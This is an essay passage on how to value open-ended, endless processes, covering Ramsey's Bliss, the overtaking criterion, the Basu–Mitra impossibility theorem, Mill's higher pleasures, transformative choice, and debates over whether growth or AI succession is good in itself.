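Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far each generation falls short of it. Suppose that on one path the first generation falls short by 8 and the shortfall halves with each generation, for a total of 16. On another, the shortfall starts at 9 and drops by 60% with each generation, for a total of 15. The second path is better, even though its first generation is worse off.

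Summing the shortfalls from Bliss works only if there is such a limit and people approach it quickly enough. Shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. If a process can keep producing greater goods without limit, there is no Bliss to measure from.

In 1965, Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker found a way to compare streams of value without calculating their totals. Under their overtaking criterion, the better stream is the one whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. For example, a stream that brings 2 every year beats one that brings 5 in the first year and 1 every year after that. The running totals are equal in the fourth year, and the steady stream leads from the fifth year on.

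Some pairs never settle down like this:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A leads in odd years and B in even years, so the criterion cannot rank them. We can't call them equally good either. If they were, adding half a unit to A in the first year should make A better than B, but the lead would still alternate forever.

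Even when the criterion can rank every pair of options, there may be no best one. The mathematician David Gale imagined dividing a cake that never goes stale among infinitely many generations. Whenever one generation has more than another, evening out their shares improves the division. But the only equal division gives every generation nothing, which is the worst outcome.

### Why no score respects both conditions

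The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function can give every endless stream of values a real-number score while meeting two conditions. The first is that a stream must score higher than another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. The second is that swapping the values of any two periods must leave the score unchanged, so that no period gets special treatment.

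Streams of 0s and 1s are enough to prove this.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and assign one to each period.
2. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let S(p) be the stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is below p, and a 0 in the rest. Let S⁺(p) be the same stream with one of its 0s raised to 1. S⁺(p) is an improvement on S(p), so there must be a gap between their scores.
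3. Take a larger number q. S(q) has infinitely many 1s that S(p) lacks. If the extra 1 in S⁺(p) falls where S(q) has a 0, we can swap it with one of those periods. After the swap, S(q) is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, so S(q) scores higher than S⁺(p).
4. The gaps for different values of p therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

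Peter Diamond had published a similar result in 1965, crediting it to Menahem Yaari, but he also assumed that slightly different streams get similar scores. Basu and Mitra showed that the impossibility doesn't depend on this assumption. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) extended the result to the overtaking criterion, showing that no function can assign scores that agree with it.

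This theorem rules out scores altogether, whereas the Archimedean theorem only limited the gaps between them. But the proof relies on there being more streams than fractions. There are no more streams that computer programs could generate than there are fractions, so we could turn a complete ranking of those streams into scores, as we can with a ranking of programs. Finding that ranking is the hard part. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that, for endless streams in general, nobody can explicitly write down a complete ranking that meets both conditions.

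A stronger form of equal treatment, under which rearranging all the years at once leaves a stream's value unchanged, fails even without scores. Such a rearrangement could turn a stream with one good year in every two into a stream with one good year in every four, because each has an endless supply of good and bad years. Equal treatment would make the two streams equally valuable, although the first is better in infinitely many years and worse in none.

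Anyone who values an endless process has to discount later benefits, ignore some improvements, or do without a numerical score. Doing without a score seems the smallest loss, since a person choosing between two plans only needs to know which is better. The overtaking criterion can often rank them, by preferring the plan whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But applying it requires knowledge of the whole future, because a plan that has led for a million years may still fall behind.

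### Goods with no exchange rate

All these methods assume that each year's value is already expressed as a number. But an open-ended process may produce new kinds of good, as the evolution of hearing eventually led to music, and nobody knows how much a symphony is worth compared with a good dinner.

In *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861, John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better than others in quality, not only in quantity. His test for comparing two pleasures was to ask people who know both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other they could enjoy, it is the higher pleasure. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and he expected people who know both kinds of pleasure to choose a life that uses their higher faculties even if it left them less content.

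On this view no number of dinners adds up to a symphony, so the Archimedean property fails. A score can still get the order right if higher pleasures come in whole units. We could give a life with h symphonies and d dinners a score of

h + d / (1 + d)

A life with three symphonies and nine dinners would then score 3.9, just below one with four symphonies and no dinners. The first dinner adds 0.5 and the ninth only about 0.01, but this is a result of the formula and doesn't mean that people enjoy later dinners less. If higher pleasures could vary by any amount, however small, no score would work, for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

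Critics of Mill ask where the higher pleasures stop. A hundred pleasures could be ranked from hearing a great symphony down to scratching an itch, each only slightly worse than the one before. If enough of each pleasure can make up for losing the next better one, then a vast amount of scratching can make up for losing the symphony. To avoid this conclusion, Mill has to say that somewhere in the series there are two neighbouring pleasures, barely different in quality, such that no amount of the worse one makes up for losing the better. This is consistent, but hard to believe of any particular pair.

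Mill's view would also have odd consequences for a process that keeps producing higher kinds of good. People would have to give up any amount of what they now enjoy for a small step towards the next kind. Their successors would have to do the same, so nobody would ever have reason to stop and enjoy the goods already reached. This resembles the saving rate of nearly 100%, but it couldn't be moderated because Mill's view allows no exchange rate between lower and higher goods.

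Mill thought that experienced judges could rank pleasures, but some goods may have no ranking. Suppose a woman can't decide between careers as a lawyer and as a cellist, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better career, but it probably wouldn't settle the matter for her. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz take cases like this to show that the careers are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable but may be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Others think the woman doesn't know which career is better. She could test that explanation by learning more about both, but this would help only if the careers already existed and her tastes stayed the same.

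Mill's test has a similar weakness for an open-ended process. Nobody alive has experienced the goods it will produce next, so there are no judges yet. By the time there are, the process may have changed what they care about. A wine expert who looks down on cheap wine may have learned to recognise a better pleasure, or may have lost the ability to enjoy an ordinary one.

### When the standard changes too

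Weinbaum and Veitas think this is how values normally work. They object that an agent with a fixed measure of value has nothing left to explore once it reaches the maximum. They object similarly to enactivism, the theory that living things create their own values by maintaining themselves, because it still starts with one fixed value, the preservation of the individual's identity.

Weinbaum and Veitas hold that values form along with the individuals that have them. At first these values may be vague or contradict each other. Some later become stable. An individual that keeps a value within a narrow range, as a mammal keeps its body temperature, becomes partly defined by that value.

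Their point about exhausted exploration doesn't hold for every fixed measure. In Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, the designer fixes the rewards at the start, and the agent still never runs out of things to learn. Their larger point, that values have a history, is surely true, but that history doesn't show whether a value is good, since buyers and sellers can settle on a stable price for a slave.

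Changing values make it hard to rate a process as a whole. A monastery founded to copy scripture might slowly become a university and abandon religion. Its professors would celebrate a change that its founders would have called a disaster. An outsider could describe every step of the change without finding a reason to prefer either judgment.

People face a small version of this problem in major life decisions. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Choosing the self we want to be*, uses the example of having a first child. The experience is epistemically transformative, meaning that someone has to go through it to know what it is like. It can also be personally transformative, because it may change the parent's deepest preferences. This makes it hard to follow the standard advice, which is to estimate the value of each outcome and choose the best. A person who has never had a child can't easily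 estimate the value of having one, and doesn't know whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have later.

A couple can at least ask parents, although other people's reports may not fit them. But nobody can report on a kind of life that has never existed. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests asking whether we want to discover what our new preferences would be. That gives some value to change itself, but a person could reasonably want to discover one new life and not another, and the suggestion doesn't help much with choosing between them.

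In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. The present self must take account of future selves because they will live with the result, and of past selves if it benefits from sacrifices they made. It may give its own values somewhat more weight.

Suppose a man rates staying childless at 6 and being a father at 4, but would rate fatherhood at 9 once he had adopted. If he stays childless, his values won't change, so that option scores 6. If his present and future selves get equal weight, adopting scores 6.5, so he should adopt. If his present self gets 70% of the weight, adopting scores 5.5, so he should not. Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open. The calculation also assumes that a 9 means the same to both selves, which is doubtful because they may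 use the scale differently.

Weighting brings back the original problem in an endless process, because there are infinitely many later selves or generations, each with its own standards. If all these standards get the same positive weight, the weights add up to infinity. If the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, later standards count for less and less, which is a form of discounting.

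Counting future approval also rewards changes that produce their own supporters. If a cult could reliably make its converts love it, every future self would rate it highly. A defender of Pettigrew's approach could discount values that come from manipulation, but would then need a way to tell manipulation from growing up that didn't rely on the future selves alone.

### Whether growth is good in itself

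One answer is that continued growth is good whatever it leads to. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, borrows the word "potentia" from the philosopher Spinoza for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going. He thinks expanding these powers matters more than the survival of any one species. In a talk described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared humanity to a torch carrying a precious flame, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further.

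His case is better than it first sounds. For most of its history, life on Earth consisted of single cells, and a list of good things that suited those cells would not have included friendship, music or mathematics. Everything we care about depends on growth that went beyond earlier standards, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best things possible were the ones people already enjoy. Allowing only growth that people now approve of may repeat the mistake of limiting what is good to what suited the cells.

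The good things that growth has led to don't show that growth is good in itself. To test that, we need a case where it leads to nothing else. In 1903, G. E. Moore tested beauty this way. He asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody could ever see, and claimed that the beautiful one would still be better. We can test growth the same way by imagining two planets that nobody will ever visit. Crystals on the first keep growing into new and more complicated forms that can do more and more, while those on the second never change. If the first planet doesn't seem better, it is probably because nobody is there to enjoy or use anything.

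Faggella's flame may not pass this test either, because according to Vox it is the flame of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. A successor with enormous powers that could not experience anything would not carry it. On that reading, his argument depends partly on beings who benefit, and growing powers are valuable mainly because they make more and better experience possible.

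Someone could still hold that growth is one good among several. On this view, the hospital bacteria have some value because their range of powers is growing, but the harm to patients outweighs it. This view is consistent, but it requires a way to weigh growth against suffering. Without one, we can't say how much harm a given amount of growth would justify.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, takes the opposite view that value is always value to someone. On this view, a medicine is good because it helps patients, and new knowledge is good because people enjoy it or use it. The view also explains why a process can go further and become worse, which is puzzling if going further makes it good. Samuel doesn't want to keep people as they are, since humans have always changed, and she thinks traditional humanism has no good answer about which changes to welcome.

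Her principle doesn't favour humans by itself. If an AI successor could benefit from things, it would be someone too, and its life could have value to it. To favour humans, she also needs to claim that benefits to a successor don't make up for the loss of the people it replaces. Most of us accept something like that, since we would not let a family die to make room for a happier one.

The principle is also hard to apply to the distant future. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who meets whom, and so which people are born. After a few centuries, two policies would lead to populations with hardly anyone in common. Almost nobody in the worse-off population could complain that the other policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it. To judge one future worse, we have to compare how well different people's lives would go, which brings back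 the problem of adding them up.

In a discussion of handing decisions to AI, Forethought, a research organisation, argues that human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway, so unfamiliar values are not a drawback specific to a future that AI decides. It proposes a deal in which present values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The point about changing values is fair, but leaving descendants with different values is not the same as dying out. The deal avoids some of the conflict, but whoever manages the distant regions would still have to know what value is.

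### Searching without a target

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman give a practical reason not to fix the standard in advance. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that an ambitious objective often misleads the people who pursue it, because the steps that lead to it don't resemble it. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and someone who had set out to build a computer a century earlier would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

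One test of the idea used simulated robots that evolved to find their way through a maze. One version of the program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. These tended to get stuck in dead ends near it, because getting out meant first moving away. The other version ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up somewhere new. On a difficult maze, the search for novelty found the way out in 39 of 40 runs, and the search for the exit succeeded in 3.

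The result depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering off in any direction, and the search rarely found the exit. An endless process has the same problem on a larger scale, because there are always more new things to try than useful ones. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest aims, but for more ambitious ones they rely on people's sense of what is interesting, which is also a standard, even if an unwritten one.

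Their argument covers how to find good things but not what makes them good. In the maze experiment, they still counted a run as a success only if a robot reached the exit. A person can therefore search without a target and still judge each discovery by whom it helps. Alexander Fleming was not looking for a medicine when mould got into one of his dishes of bacteria in 1928. Other scientists later developed the mould's product, penicillin, into a drug, and doctors judged it by whether their patients recovered.
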